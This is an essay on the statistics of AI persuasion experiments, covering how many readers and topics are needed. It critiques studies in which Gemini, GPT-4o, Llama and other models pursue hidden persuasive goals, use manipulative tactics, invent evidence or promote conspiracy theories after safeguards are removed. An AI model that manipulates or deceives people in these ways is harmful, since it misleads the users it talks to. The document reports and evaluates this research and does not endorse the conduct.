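Those comparisons have the opposite weakness, because they treat the 47 volunteers as fixed. The confidence intervals come from resampling the questions but not the people. The sample size is likewise justified by the 62 questions per model, with 47 described as the largest number of people who could feasibly complete the work. Treating the volunteers as fixed does no harm when the gap is 30 points, but it could in an experiment on belief shifts of a few points.

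### The limit set by too few readers

Too few readers limit power in the same way as too few items, because readers and items play the same role in the standard error formula given earlier. With a fixed panel of readers, adding items therefore raises power only up to a limit.

Under the same assumptions as before, including a reader spread of 8 points, differences between 47 readers add 64/47 = 1.36 to the squared standard error. Detecting a 3-point shift with 80 per cent power requires a total of at most 1.147, so 47 readers are too few, however many questions each one answers.

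| Questions answered by each of 47 readers | Total responses | Power to detect a 3-point shift |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | 2,914 | 38% |
| 250 | 11,750 | 59% |
| 620 | 29,140 | 66% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 71% |

The earlier plan, with 380 readers, 200 questions and 10 questions per reader, reaches 80 per cent power with only 3,800 responses. A panel of 47 readers would fall short of that even if it produced as many responses as Aledhari and colleagues collected. Reaching 80 per cent takes at least 56 readers by the simple formula, or 58 by the exact calculation. The same minimums apply to items, because the assumed spread is equal for readers and items. Power cannot exceed about 58 per cent with 35 readers, or about 19 per cent with ten, however many answers they judge.

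Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues (2019), in *Power contours*, describe the same limit for laboratory experiments in which each person completes many trials. The standard deviation of people's measured effects is

√(σ_b² + σ_w²/k)

where σ_b is the true spread between people, σ_w is the noise in a single trial and k is the number of trials per person. More trials shrink the second term but leave the first untouched. In all eight datasets that Baker and colleagues examined, the noise within people was larger than the differences between them, so extra trials helped at first. In a gambling task, raising the number of trials from 5 to 40 cut the number of participants needed from 400 to 200. Beyond some point, further trials made little difference.

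For misleading answers, under the assumptions used here, that point comes fairly early, at about 39 questions, when the noise in a reader's measured shift has fallen to the size of the true spread between readers. Adding more questions after that, however many, could reduce the readers' contribution to the squared standard error by at most half.

Small panels work well when the effect is large compared with the reader spread. In one of Baker and colleagues' datasets, people responded 51 milliseconds more slowly when a cue drew their attention to the wrong side of a screen, and the true effect varied between people by only 41 milliseconds. Eight people with more than 50 trials each were enough for high power. In the example here, however, the reader spread is nearly three times the average shift.

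An analysis that leaves out the variation between readers can produce false positives. Suppose 47 readers each answer 620 questions, the true average shift is zero, and the model has a random slope for questions but none for readers. The analysis will then find a false effect about half the time. With 62 questions, it would do so about 13 per cent of the time, so collecting ten times as many judgments from the same people makes the error much more likely.

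## Thousands of participants and a few topics: Google DeepMind's manipulation study

Google DeepMind's manipulation study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), tested Google's model Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, but on only 13 topics. Unlike a study with a small panel, it is limited by its number of topics rather than its number of readers. Google DeepMind (2026) describes these evaluations as the foundation for how it tests its models for harmful manipulation, so the results matter outside research.

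### How the study worked

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments, one for each combination of three countries and three domains (public policy, finance and health). Participants first gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned about a third of them to read six static cards, and the rest to chat with Gemini for at least five exchanges. Both the cards and Gemini's replies supported one side.

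Gemini had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. With *explicit steering*, Gemini was also told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. With *non-explicit steering*, it was instead told not to deceive people or make things up.

Afterwards, participants gave their view again. If the goal matched a participant's first view, the researchers recorded whether that view strengthened by at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, so someone who started at 60 had to reach 80. If the goal opposed the first view, they recorded whether the participant changed sides. Participants could then take two actions, one that cost nothing (signing a petition or asking to see an adviser) and one that involved their bonus payment.

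These outcomes measure movement towards whichever side the researchers assigned, not towards a falsehood, because a question such as whether Britain should build high-speed rail has no factual answer to look up. But the sampling problem is the same as for misleading answers.

The table compares Gemini with the cards using odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't, so an odds ratio of 2 means the odds were twice as high after talking to Gemini as after reading the cards.

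| Outcome | Steering | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View strengthened | Explicit | 1.46 | 4.76 | 1.04 |
| View strengthened | Non-explicit | 1.39 | 3.53 | 0.73 |
| Changed sides | Explicit | 2.10 | 3.44 | 1.42 |
| Changed sides | Non-explicit | 1.83 | 3.05 | 0.79 |
| Free action | Explicit | 1.34 | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| Free action | Non-explicit | 1.25 | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| Action with money | Explicit | 1.25 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
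| Action with money | Non-explicit | 1.25 | 1.38 | 1.02 |

In policy and finance, Gemini clearly changed views more than the cards did. In health, only explicit steering made more people change sides than the cards did, and non-explicit steering was significantly worse than the cards at strengthening views. The effects on actions were smaller. For example, about 40 per cent of participants signed the petition after explicit steering and 34 per cent after the cards.

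### Thirteen topics and 6,812 conversations

The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three policies chosen for their country. Indian participants discussed farm subsidies, a national minimum wage or the status of gig workers. Americans discussed public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid or live facial recognition by police. British participants discussed tax on private schools, high-speed rail or, like the Americans, live facial recognition, so the study covered eight policies.

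In finance, the study used two pairs of invented funds, each with a safe fund and a risky one. Participants in each country saw one pair, and British and American participants saw the same one. In health, participants chose one of three concerns (sleep, digestion or inflammation) and compared two invented supplements for it. The concerns and supplements were the same in every country.

The conversations varied far more than their topics did. Gemini replied to what each participant typed, so the study contains 6,812 different conversations. But all 2,289 finance conversations were about the same two pairs of funds, so, as in the earlier sunscreen example, anything peculiar to one pair affects every conversation about it.

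In the control group, everyone assigned to the same side of a topic read the same six cards. A weak set of cards therefore makes Gemini look more persuasive on that topic.

Letting participants choose their health topic also reduces the effective number of topics. If 60 per cent chose sleep and 20 per cent chose each of the other two (an assumed split), the average would be about as reliable as one from 2.3 equally popular topics.

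### What the chi-squared tests cover

Akbulut and colleagues compared the groups with chi-squared tests, which check whether an outcome is more common in some groups than chance would explain. They combined all the topics and countries within a domain and counted each participant as one independent observation. This treats the topics as fixed, so the tests can't show whether the results would hold for new topics, such as a fourth British policy or a third pair of funds.

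Another limitation is that the researchers combined the two Gemini groups with the group that read cards when they tested for differences between countries. They found that Indian participants differed from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, and concluded that results on manipulation from one region may not hold in another. That may well be true, but these tests don't show it, because they compare how often people changed their views or took an action, and a third of those people never spoke to an AI. If Indian participants are more willing to see a health adviser, the test will detect a difference even if Gemini has the same effect everywhere.

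A better test would compare the gap between Gemini and the cards across countries. Health is the best domain for this because all three countries had the same supplements. India and Britain had no policy in common, so a difference between them in the policy domain could come from the people or from the policies.

### Whether manipulation differs between domains

One of the study's main conclusions is that manipulation depends on the domain. Akbulut and colleagues found Gemini highly effective in finance, less so in policy and least effective in health. For the topics and cards they used, the difference between finance and policy is far too large to be due to chance. For strengthened views under explicit steering, the 95 per cent interval for the odds ratio is 3.65 to 6.21 in finance and 1.17 to 1.81 in policy.

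But the domains differed in much more than their subject.

| | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of topic | Random | One pair of funds per country | Participant's choice |
| What participants rated | Support for a policy | How to split an imaginary sum | Preference for one of two supplements |
| How the cards were presented | Opinions from search results | Views of financial analysts | Reviews from a focus group |
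| Action with money | Donate part of the bonus | Invest an extra bonus that could double or halve | Give up part of the bonus for a trial supply |

The difference in the last row alone could explain why people's decisions about money followed their beliefs more closely in finance. Investing a bonus gives people a chance of getting more back, while donating it means losing it.

The cards matter even more. The next table shows the share of participants whose views strengthened, which the odds ratios conceal.

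| Domain | Cards | Gemini, non-explicit | Gemini, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Finance | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Health | 58% | 50% | 59% |

With explicit steering, Gemini strengthened views least often in finance, yet its odds ratio was by far the highest there, at 4.76. The ratio is high because the finance cards strengthened views much less often than the policy or health cards did. If the finance cards had worked as well as the policy cards, the ratio would have been about 1.1. If they had worked as well as the health cards, it would have been about 0.7, and Gemini would have been less effective than the cards.

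Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that more effective cards could partly explain the differences between domains, and that the health cards were unusually effective. They suggest that people may find focus-group reviews more appealing than analysts' views or search results. This seems plausible from the cards. One health card is a rave review from somebody who fell asleep within 15 minutes, while one finance card warns that a safe fund might not keep up with inflation.

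Manipulation may still differ between domains, although this design can't separate the effect of the domain from the effects of the task and the cards. The finance cards may have done badly because people's investment choices are hard to shift, in which case Gemini's 49 per cent is impressive. Even without a comparison with the cards, finance had the highest share of people changing sides under explicit steering (65 per cent, against 55 in health and 49 in policy). Participants also rated Gemini as less knowledgeable and more repetitive in health, which the researchers think may be due to its safety training.

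The small number of topics also makes the comparison between finance and policy less certain. Under explicit steering, the gap in strengthened views between Gemini and the cards was 32 percentage points in finance and 9 in policy. The difference of 23 points is about six standard errors if the topics are treated as fixed. If the gap instead varies between topics with a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference is only about 2.6 standard errors, because the study used just two pairs of funds and eight policies. With a standard deviation of 15 points, it is about 1.8 standard errors and no longer significant.

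Adding topics would solve this second problem but not the first. Even with 100 pairs of funds and 100 policies, researchers couldn't separate the effect of the domain from the effect of the task if they kept the same kinds of cards. To compare domains, they would need to use the same rating scale, method of choosing topics and kind of control text in each. They could also add a control group that reads nothing persuasive, which would show how much the cards themselves influenced people.

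### Which findings survive

The study firmly establishes that Gemini 3 Pro could change people's views on several of these topics more than one-sided cards did. This shows that the model has some ability to manipulate or persuade, which is useful for a company deciding what safeguards it needs.

The policy results probably also extend to other policies of this kind, at least for changing sides. Explicit steering raised the share of participants who changed sides by 18 points. This increase would still be significant in a t test across eight policies if the effect varied between policies with a standard deviation of up to about 20 points. For strengthened views, the increase was 9 points, and the standard deviation could be at most about 8. In health, the share who changed sides rose by 9 points, which is too little to support a general conclusion from three concerns.

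The comparison between explicit and non-explicit steering avoids the problem with the cards, because both groups talked to Gemini about the same topics. In the policy conversations, another language model counted manipulative tactics in 30 per cent of Gemini's replies with explicit steering and 9 per cent without it. Yet 49 per cent of people changed sides in one group and 46 per cent in the other. More frequent manipulation evidently didn't make a huge difference on these policies, although the margin of error allows for an advantage of nearly 10 points. In health, explicit steering worked better (55 per cent against 41), so researchers would need more topics in both domains to find out when these tactics help.

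### Seven models ranked on two issues

A larger experiment used even fewer topics. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 Americans in two studies. The only issues were raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour and letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college tuition that states charge their residents.

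In the second study, the models argued against each participant's existing view. The table shows how many percentage points each model added to the share of people on its side, compared with people who watched an unrelated video.

| Model | Immigration, arguing for | Immigration, arguing against | Minimum wage, arguing for | Minimum wage, arguing against | Pooled estimate (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
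| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31 | 7 | 20 | 16 | 19 (5) |
| GPT-5 | 23 | 9 | 18 | 14 | 16 (3) |
| Gemini 3 | 25 | 5 | 15 | 13 | 15 (4) |
| Grok 4 | 19 | 5 | 13 | 10 | 12 (3) |

Chen and colleagues conclude from the similar rankings on the two issues that a model's persuasiveness generalises across issues. The ranking is stronger than it looks from the standard errors in the last column. Those errors allow for variation between issues and stances, and they are about as large as the gaps between the models. But every model did much better when arguing for the immigration policy than against it, and this shared variation cancels when two models are compared. The reliability of the ranking depends on how much the gap between two models varies across issues and stances.

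Claude's lead over Grok was 12, 2, 7 and 6 points in the four columns. The average is 6.8 points with a standard error of 2.1, which is barely significant in a t test on four numbers. Its lead over GPT-5 averaged 2.9 points with a standard error of 2.2, so chance could easily explain it. The t test overstates the evidence even for the lead over Grok, because the four columns cover only two issues. If each model's strength varied at random from issue to issue, one of the four models would come last on both issues a quarter of the time.

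The order at the top also depends on the measure. When agreement was measured on the full five-point scale, instead of just by which side people were on, Claude came first on immigration, but GPT-5 came first on the minimum wage, with Claude third. Grok came last on both. So there is fairly good evidence that Grok 4 was less persuasive than the others on these two issues, but weak evidence that Claude was the most persuasive model in general.

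Chen and colleagues had planned to combine their results using a method that treats the issues and stances as fixed, but switched to one that treats them as random. The new method fits their conclusion better but works poorly with so few numbers. For Claude, it estimated the spread between the two stances as zero on the minimum wage and 17 points on immigration. The resulting standard errors were 1.4 points for the minimum wage and 12 for immigration, although both came from the same design with similar numbers of people. As described earlier, software given only a few items can estimate that they don't vary even when they do.

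The claim that the models outperform campaign advertisements depends on even fewer examples. In the first study, chatbots added 20 points on immigration and a human advocate in a video added 14. But this comparison used a single 43-second video, while conversations could last over eight minutes. A technical fault left the minimum-wage video blank, so the researchers used an estimate from an earlier experiment, which had tested one advertisement on a different sample. The claim is therefore based on two advertisements, and a better one might have beaten the chatbots.

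Testing few issues also makes it hard to explain why results conflict. The experiments on 707 issues, covered in the next section, had found that models persuade best when told to use facts and evidence. Chen and colleagues used the same instruction and found no overall benefit. The instruction helped Claude and Grok but reduced GPT-5's effect from 20 points to 11. They suggest that the newer models respond differently. That may be right, but facts may also help less than usual on the two issues they tested.

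### A warning tested on eight topics

A smaller experiment supports its main conclusion better. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask for advice from a version of Gemini with a harmful hidden goal, such as pushing someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. About half used an interface called DISARM, which warned them after the model's third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative and then labelled the tactics in each reply.

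Without warnings, people's beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points towards the model's goal on a scale from 0 to 100. With warnings, they moved 3.3 points. After adjusting for topic, the difference was 12.1 points with a standard error of 2.1. (Neither group received honest advice, so the 15.3 points include any change that an ordinary conversation would have caused.)

The participants discussed eight topics, including overwork and whether to trust companies with personal data. The main analysis was a mixed model with a random intercept for topic but no random slope, so it didn't allow the warning's effect to vary by topic. Smith and colleagues tested for such variation separately and found no sign of it (p = 0.49).

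With about 60 people per topic, each topic's measured effect has a standard error of about 6 points from noise alone, so that check could easily miss some variation. The published test result is compatible with a true spread between topics of zero to about 10 points. But the finding would remain significant with a spread of up to about 12 points, even allowing for some topics being more popular than others. Eight topics are therefore enough to show that the warning works on average for topics like these.

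The topics weren't typical. Smith and colleagues chose the eight statements that had produced the largest shifts in an earlier study, and participants then picked from the ones they believed least and were least sure about. This is a sensible way to test a warning, because a warning can only prevent a shift that would otherwise happen. But the 12 points are probably too high for other topics. If the model moved people by only 5 points and the warning again removed 78 per cent of that, the benefit would be about 4 points. Detecting it with 80 per cent power would take around 1,100 people and, if the effect varied between topics with a standard deviation of 5 points, at least 15 topics.

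The warnings were also unusually accurate, because the model recorded which tactic it was about to use and the interface displayed that record. When the researchers had another model identify the tactics from the text alone, it hardly agreed with human judges. A real product would have to rely on that kind of detection, and adding topics to this experiment wouldn't show how well it would work.

### When a few topics are enough

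A few topics are enough when the average effect is large compared with the item spread, as the earlier formula for the minimum number of items implies. The next table shows how large the effect must be for a t test across topics to have 80 per cent power with unlimited participants.

| Number of topics | Average effect needed, as a multiple of the item spread | If the spread is 4 points | If the spread is 8 points |
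|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.5 | 46 points | 92 points |
| 3 | 3.3 | 13 points | 26 points |
| 4 | 2.1 | 9 points | 17 points |
| 8 | 1.2 | 5 points | 9 points |
| 20 | 0.7 | 3 points | 5 points |

Going from two topics to four helps a lot and takes almost no extra work when a study already has thousands of participants. Two topics are nearly useless by this standard because they provide only one difference from which to estimate the spread. To meet it, the 32-point gap in finance would have to come with a spread between pairs of funds below 3 points. With eight topics, the warning's 12-point effect could meet it with a spread of about 10 points.

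A researcher who knows from other experiments how much results vary between topics needs fewer topics. If the gap between Gemini and the cards varied by 10 points between pairs of funds, as assumed earlier, the 32-point gap in finance would have a standard error of about 7.5. That would be good evidence that Gemini beats this kind of card for other funds too, even though the study used only two pairs.

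It is hard to find an existing estimate of how much effects vary between topics. Chen and colleagues estimated spreads of 5 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model, but from only four combinations of issue and stance. Small effects that vary little are the hardest case, because a few topics would be enough to detect them, but the researcher needs many topics to find out that they vary little.

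## Hundreds of topics: the 707-issue persuasion experiments

A study with thousands of participants can spread them across many topics. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in the UK with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. That was enough to measure some differences of less than one point on a scale from 0 to 100, which an experiment with only a handful of topics could not do reliably.

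### How the experiments worked

Each participant rated a policy on three questions, such as whether it would have good consequences. Most then chatted with a model that tried to persuade them to support the policy, while a control group mostly chatted about something harmless, such as cats or office work. A few participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead. Everyone then rated the policy again. The persuasive effect is the difference in final ratings between the persuaded group and the control group.

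| Experiment | Issues | Participants | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, first conversation | 10 | 29,560 | 13, from very small ones to GPT-4o |
| Study 1, second conversation | 697 | 28,549 | GPT-4o |
| Study 2 | 697 | 27,605 | Two Llama models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 |
| Study 3 | 697 | 19,812 | Two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Grok 3 |

The 707 issues are the ten from the first conversation plus the 697 from the others, and no single experiment used them all. The total of 76,977 counts some people more than once, and 42,357 different people took part.

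The smallest of the models, all now obsolete, moved people's views by about 1 point, and the best version of GPT-4o moved them by nearly 12. A month after Study 1, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

### Where the 697 issues came from

Hackenburg and colleagues took the first ten issues from YouGov polls, choosing issues that covered different policy areas and split the public fairly evenly. For the longer list, they collected 611 topics from YouGov's website. GPT-4o removed topics that were irrelevant to British politics, too specific to Britain, or about named people, which left 384. The researchers also chose 15 policy areas. GPT-4o divided each into six sub-topics and wrote two liberal and two conservative stances on each sub-topic, adding 360 stances. The researchers then removed unclear or unsuitable entries from the combined list by hand, leaving 697.

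The 707 issues aren't a random sample from a defined population, but the researchers didn't pick them for being easy to persuade people about. The list leans towards Labour, with 49 per cent of the stances classed as closer to Labour and 31 per cent as closer to the Conservatives. This hardly affects the average, because even if models were 2 points more persuasive on the Labour stances, equalising the two shares would change it by only about 0.2 points.

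The 697 stances are also not fully independent, because up to four come from the same sub-topic. If half of the variation between the stances GPT-4o wrote were shared within sub-topics (an assumed figure), the list would be equivalent to about 400 unrelated issues, still far more than in any other experiment described so far.

### Why more issues cost so little precision

Suppose 7,000 people each discuss one issue, half with a persuasive model and half in a control group. Each issue is discussed by 700 people if there are ten issues, or by ten people if there are 700. Either way, the average effect compares 3,500 people with 3,500 others, and each person's rating is about equally noisy. Using more issues therefore reduces the error due to issues while leaving the noise from participants roughly the same.

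With only a few people per issue, the persuaded group may happen to get more popular policies than the control group, which adds a little noise. Hackenburg and colleagues removed most of it by adjusting for each participant's first rating. After this adjustment, spreading participants over more issues evidently did not make the final ratings noisier. The published standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 17 points when GPT-4o and similar models discussed the ten issues, and 16 when GPT-4o discussed the 697.

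Conversations also make extra issues easy to prepare. The researchers needed only one sentence per issue, because the model wrote the arguments during each conversation.

By covering so many issues, the researchers gave up precise estimates for each one. In the second conversation of Study 1, each issue had about 37 participants in the persuasion group and four in the control group. The estimated effect on any one issue therefore has a standard error of about 5 points, far too large to rank the issues.

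### Ten issues compared with 697

In the standard error formula given earlier, the issues add t²/q to the squared standard error, where t is the item spread and q is the number of issues. With the assumed spread of 8 points, ten issues add 64/10 = 6.4, which alone would give a standard error of 2.5 points. With 707 issues, the term is 64/707 = 0.09, which alone would give 0.3 points. Using 697 issues instead gives the same rounded figures.

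Hackenburg and colleagues used ordinary regression with standard errors that allow some people's ratings to be noisier than others', but they describe no term for issues. The next table adds the missing term to the standard errors of two of their GPT-4o estimates, both from people who also answered the follow-up survey.

| Issues | Effect of GPT-4o | Published standard error | With an item spread of 8 | 95% interval |
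|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 0.39 | 2.56 | 3.0 to 14.6 |
| 697 | 9.0 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 8.2 to 9.8 |

Using a large number of issues protects a study's conclusions even when the analysis does not account for differences between issues. With ten issues, that omission makes the standard error more than six times too small. With 697, the published standard error is still too small, but correcting it would not change the conclusion.

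A more recent experiment, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), does include issues in its regression, but only as random intercepts, with no random slope for the conversation. It also repeats the analysis with each issue left out in turn, which can show whether one unusual issue produced the result but can't give a margin of error for issues outside the study.

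### How much the effects varied between issues

Clifford, Leeper and Rainey (2024) argue in *Generalizing survey experiments using topic sampling* that results may depend on the topic a researcher happens to choose. The 697-issue experiments are close to the design they recommend, but lack an estimate of how much the effect varies across issues. None of the 170 tables in the supplement to the Science paper gives effects by issue or a spread between issues.

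This is a pity, because few datasets could estimate the item spread better. Each issue's own effect is very uncertain, but there are 697 issues. If the true spread were 8 points, data from the second conversation of Study 1 alone would give a range of about 7.4 to 8.6, compared with 4.4 to 17.1 from the six-question pilot described earlier. The researchers have published their code and aggregated data, and anyone with a file that records each participant's issue could estimate the spread by fitting a random slope.

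The published results do allow a rough upper limit. In Studies 2 and 3, the standard errors imply that final ratings, adjusted for first ratings, had a standard deviation of about 9 or 10 points in the control group and 15 or 16 among people who talked to a persuasive model. If persuasion moved everyone by the same amount, the two would be equal. The extra variance is about 150, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 12 points in how far conversations moved people. (This assumes that the size of the effect is unrelated to the ordinary fluctuation in people's answers.)

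Those 12 points include differences between people, prompts, models and conversations as well as issues, so the spread between issues alone must be smaller. A spread of 8 points would mean that issues accounted for over 40 per cent of the variance. That seems high, since people differ so much in how easily they are persuaded.

The two estimates for GPT-4o also suggest that the spread across issues is less than 8 points. If it were 8, the average over ten issues would typically differ from the average over all issues by 2.5 points, and a gap as small as the observed 0.2 would occur about 6 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence, because it is a single comparison and the researchers chose the ten issues partly for their moderate public support.

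### Three differences and the samples they need

Comparing two versions of a model is harder than showing that either one persuades people, because the difference is usually smaller. If half of the participants get each version and everyone has one conversation, then

SE² = 4 × 16²/p + u²/q

Here p is the number of participants, 16 is the standard deviation of adjusted ratings, and u is the standard deviation across issues of the difference between the two versions' effects. u may be much smaller than the item spread, because both versions will usually have larger effects on issues where people are easy to persuade. The table assumes that u is 2 points and shows how many participants give 80 per cent power.

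| Comparison | Difference in points | If the difference is the same on every issue | With 697 issues | With 10 issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised or generic conversation | 0.43 | 43,500 | 57,500 | Impossible |
| Prompt asking for facts or basic prompt | 2.26 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 9,000 |
| Conversation or static message (GPT-4.5) | 3.60 | 620 | 620 | 1,100 |

If u were 4 points, ten issues would be too few for any of the three comparisons. The 697 issues would still be plenty for the last two, but detecting the effect of personalisation would take more than a million participants.

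#### Personalisation

Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models information about the participant, such as the person's first rating and the reasons for it. Over about 91,800 conversations, this personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 points (95 per cent interval 0.22 to 0.64). Models without this information moved people by 8.5 points, so personalisation made models about 5 per cent more persuasive.

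This result depends heavily on the longer list. Averaging the published estimates for the separate experiments in the same way gives a benefit of 0.01 points on the ten issues and 0.54 on the 697, so an experiment with 22,000 conversations about only those ten issues would have found no benefit.

Including the ten-issue conversations may have made the overall estimate less precise. They received about a fifth of the weight, as if they were as informative per person as the rest. If the benefit of personalisation varies between issues by 2 points, the true interval around 0.43 runs from about 0.08 to 0.78. Leaving out those conversations, which are a quarter of the data, gives 0.54, with a narrower interval from 0.26 to 0.81.

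#### Prompts

The model was most persuasive when prompted to concentrate on facts and evidence. It then moved people by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 when prompted only to be as persuasive as it could. The experiments had thousands of conversations per prompt, enough to detect this difference easily.

On the ten issues, however, telling the model to argue like a professional debater worked best. It added 1.97 points to the basic prompt's effect, while asking for facts added 1.41. In all three experiments with 697 issues, asking for facts clearly worked best, adding between 2.1 and 2.8 points, compared with 0.7 to 1.2 for the debater prompt.

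The reversal on the ten issues is small enough to be chance. It could also be due to the models, since the very small ones in the first conversation may have been bad at supplying facts, or to the choice of issues. If the gap between these two prompts had a standard deviation of 5 points across issues (an assumed figure), the standard error would be 1.6 points with ten issues, enough to reverse the order quite often, and 0.2 points with 697. This makes it less surprising that Chen and colleagues, with only two issues, found no overall benefit from asking for facts.

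#### Conversations and static messages

GPT-4o was 2.94 points more persuasive in conversation than in a static message on the ten issues, and GPT-4.5 was 3.60 points more persuasive on the 697. The published standard errors are 0.76 and 0.54, so both results look statistically significant. If the advantage of conversation varies between issues by 4 points, the first standard error rises to about 1.5 and that result is no longer significant, while the second standard error barely changes.

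### Planning for differences below one point

The same formula gives the sample size needed for any small difference. The second column shows how many participants are enough if the difference is the same on every issue. If the difference varies between issues, the last two columns show the minimum number of issues needed, even with unlimited participants.

| Difference to detect | Participants | Minimum issues if it varies by 2 points | Minimum issues if it varies by 4 points |
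|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2,000 | 8 | 32 |
| 1 point | 8,000 | 32 | 126 |
| 0.5 points | 32,000 | 126 | 503 |
| 0.25 points | 129,000 | 503 | 2,010 |

A study with twice the minimum number of issues needs twice as many participants as the second column shows, and one with four times the minimum needs only a third more than that column shows. A researcher who has already recruited tens of thousands of people has little reason to limit the number of issues.

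### What more issues cannot fix

Like Google DeepMind's study, these experiments measured support for policies rather than belief in falsehoods. The spread across items could be larger or smaller for factual questions, so a researcher studying misleading answers can use the same design but not the same numbers. Compiling a list of 700 falsehoods would also take more work, because someone has to establish that each one is false.

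Hackenburg and colleagues measured accuracy separately. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and a version with web search scored the accuracy of each from 0 to 100. It rated 81 per cent of them above 50. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers, but that check covered only 198 messages, all written by GPT-4o. The most persuasive prompt, which told models to concentrate on facts, also made some of them less accurate. With that prompt, 62 per cent of the later GPT-4o version's claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other prompts. The researchers didn't ask whether participants believed the false claims.

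One part of Study 2 came closer to testing deception. The researchers told a Llama model that it could invent evidence whenever this would be more persuasive than the truth. Compared with the ordinary request for facts, this raised the share of inaccurate claims only from about 25 to 27 per cent, and the model was 0.73 points less persuasive (interval −1.74 to +0.28). The experiment covered plenty of issues and had about 3,600 participants, but the two conditions were too similar to show what a large increase in falsehoods would do.

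A claim about models in general needs a sample of models. Hackenburg and colleagues handled this well when they tested whether larger models persuade better, treating each model's average effect as one observation. Among models they trained for conversation in the same way, a tenfold increase in training compute added 1.83 points, with an interval from 1.42 to 2.25. Among models trained for conversation by their developers, the estimate was 0.32, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. The second interval is wide because it rests on only seven models, and having the same seven discuss another thousand issues would hardly narrow it.

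All the participants and policies were British, so the experiments can't show how much effects vary between countries. Hackenburg and colleagues found similar results after weighting participants to match the census by age, sex and education, which makes the results more credible for Britain. Claims about other countries would require participants from several of them.

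## Claims supplied by participants: the conspiracy-belief experiments

Participants can supply the claims themselves, which spares researchers the work of compiling a long list of falsehoods. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 2,724 Americans across three studies to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each person then discussed the theory with a language model that argued for or against it.

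### How far the conversations moved people

Participants described their theory in a sentence or two, and an AI tool condensed this into a single statement. Participants then rated the statement from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people who rated it between 25 and 75, then assigned them at random to one side or the other. After sending the model up to ten messages, participants rated the statement again.

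All three studies used OpenAI's GPT-4o. In Study 1, the researchers used a version with nearly all its safeguards removed and gave it permission to lie. In Study 2, they used the standard version with almost the same instructions. In Study 3, they told the standard version to persuade people "without lying or inventing evidence".

| Study | Model | Participants | Change when the model argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
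|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| 2 | Standard | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| 3 | Standard, accurate claims only | 818 | +4.8 | −11.2 |

OpenAI's safeguards evidently did little to stop GPT-4o from promoting these theories. They may have made it somewhat less persuasive, since the interval for the difference between the first two studies runs from −0.75 to 4.29 points. In Study 1, participants heard the case for a theory, then learned that the model had misled them and had a second conversation that corrected its false claims. Their belief in the theory ended up about 6 points below where it had started, though this result doesn't show how well a correction would work weeks later.

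The table shows each group's change from its own starting point. The belief shift defined earlier compares misleading output with honest output, so in Study 1 it is the gap between the two groups, 25.8 points. This only approximates a comparison with honest output, because the model arguing against the theories was also allowed to lie.

### The statistics of one claim per person

When each reader discusses one claim of their own, a new reader brings a new claim. For one of the two groups, the squared standard error of the average change is

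SE² = (w² + t² + s²) / p

where p is the number of readers, w and t are the reader spread and the item spread (here, of changes from the starting belief), and s is the noise in one person's change. In the crossed designs discussed earlier, the item term was t²/q, and no number of extra readers could shrink it. Here the item term shrinks along with everything else, so there is no power ceiling.

The analysis is also much simpler. As Judd and colleagues explain, this design has a single random factor, the pair formed by a participant and their item, so an ordinary t test or regression on the pairs accounts for variation among both participants and items. According to the Psychological Statistics blog post *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Clark made a similar point in 1973, noting that the conventional F test is correct if each person gets a different sample of items, ideally a random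 one. The regression that Costello and colleagues used, which has no term for items, is therefore appropriate here, but it would be badly wrong for six shared questions.

Because participants supplied their own claims, nobody can separate w from t. The published intervals for Study 1 imply that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 17 points when the model argued for a theory and 24 when it argued against. The item spread must be smaller than these figures, but it could be almost anything below them. Perhaps every theory moves the average person by 13.7 points and the variation comes from differences between people. Or perhaps half of the theories move people by 26 points and the other half by 2, which would give an item spread of 12, with noise accounting for the remaining variation. The average and its margin of error would be the same in both cases, but in the second the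 average would poorly predict the effect of any particular theory.

This also makes the experiment less useful for planning others. Someone designing a study with 50 shared questions needs an estimate of t, which 1,092 people with one claim each can't provide. Asking each person to discuss two theories would show how much readers differ, but measuring how much theories differ requires several people to discuss the same one. A follow-up could give each of 300 theories from the first study to a few more people who are also unsure about it.

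### Which claims people bring

The population here is pairs of a person and a conspiracy theory that the person has heard of, thinks of when asked, and half believes. Each theory counts in proportion to the number of people who name it. This is a sensible population for studying chatbots, because people choose what to ask them about. It leaves out firm believers and firm sceptics, as well as rumours nobody has heard yet, which a propagandist might most want to spread.

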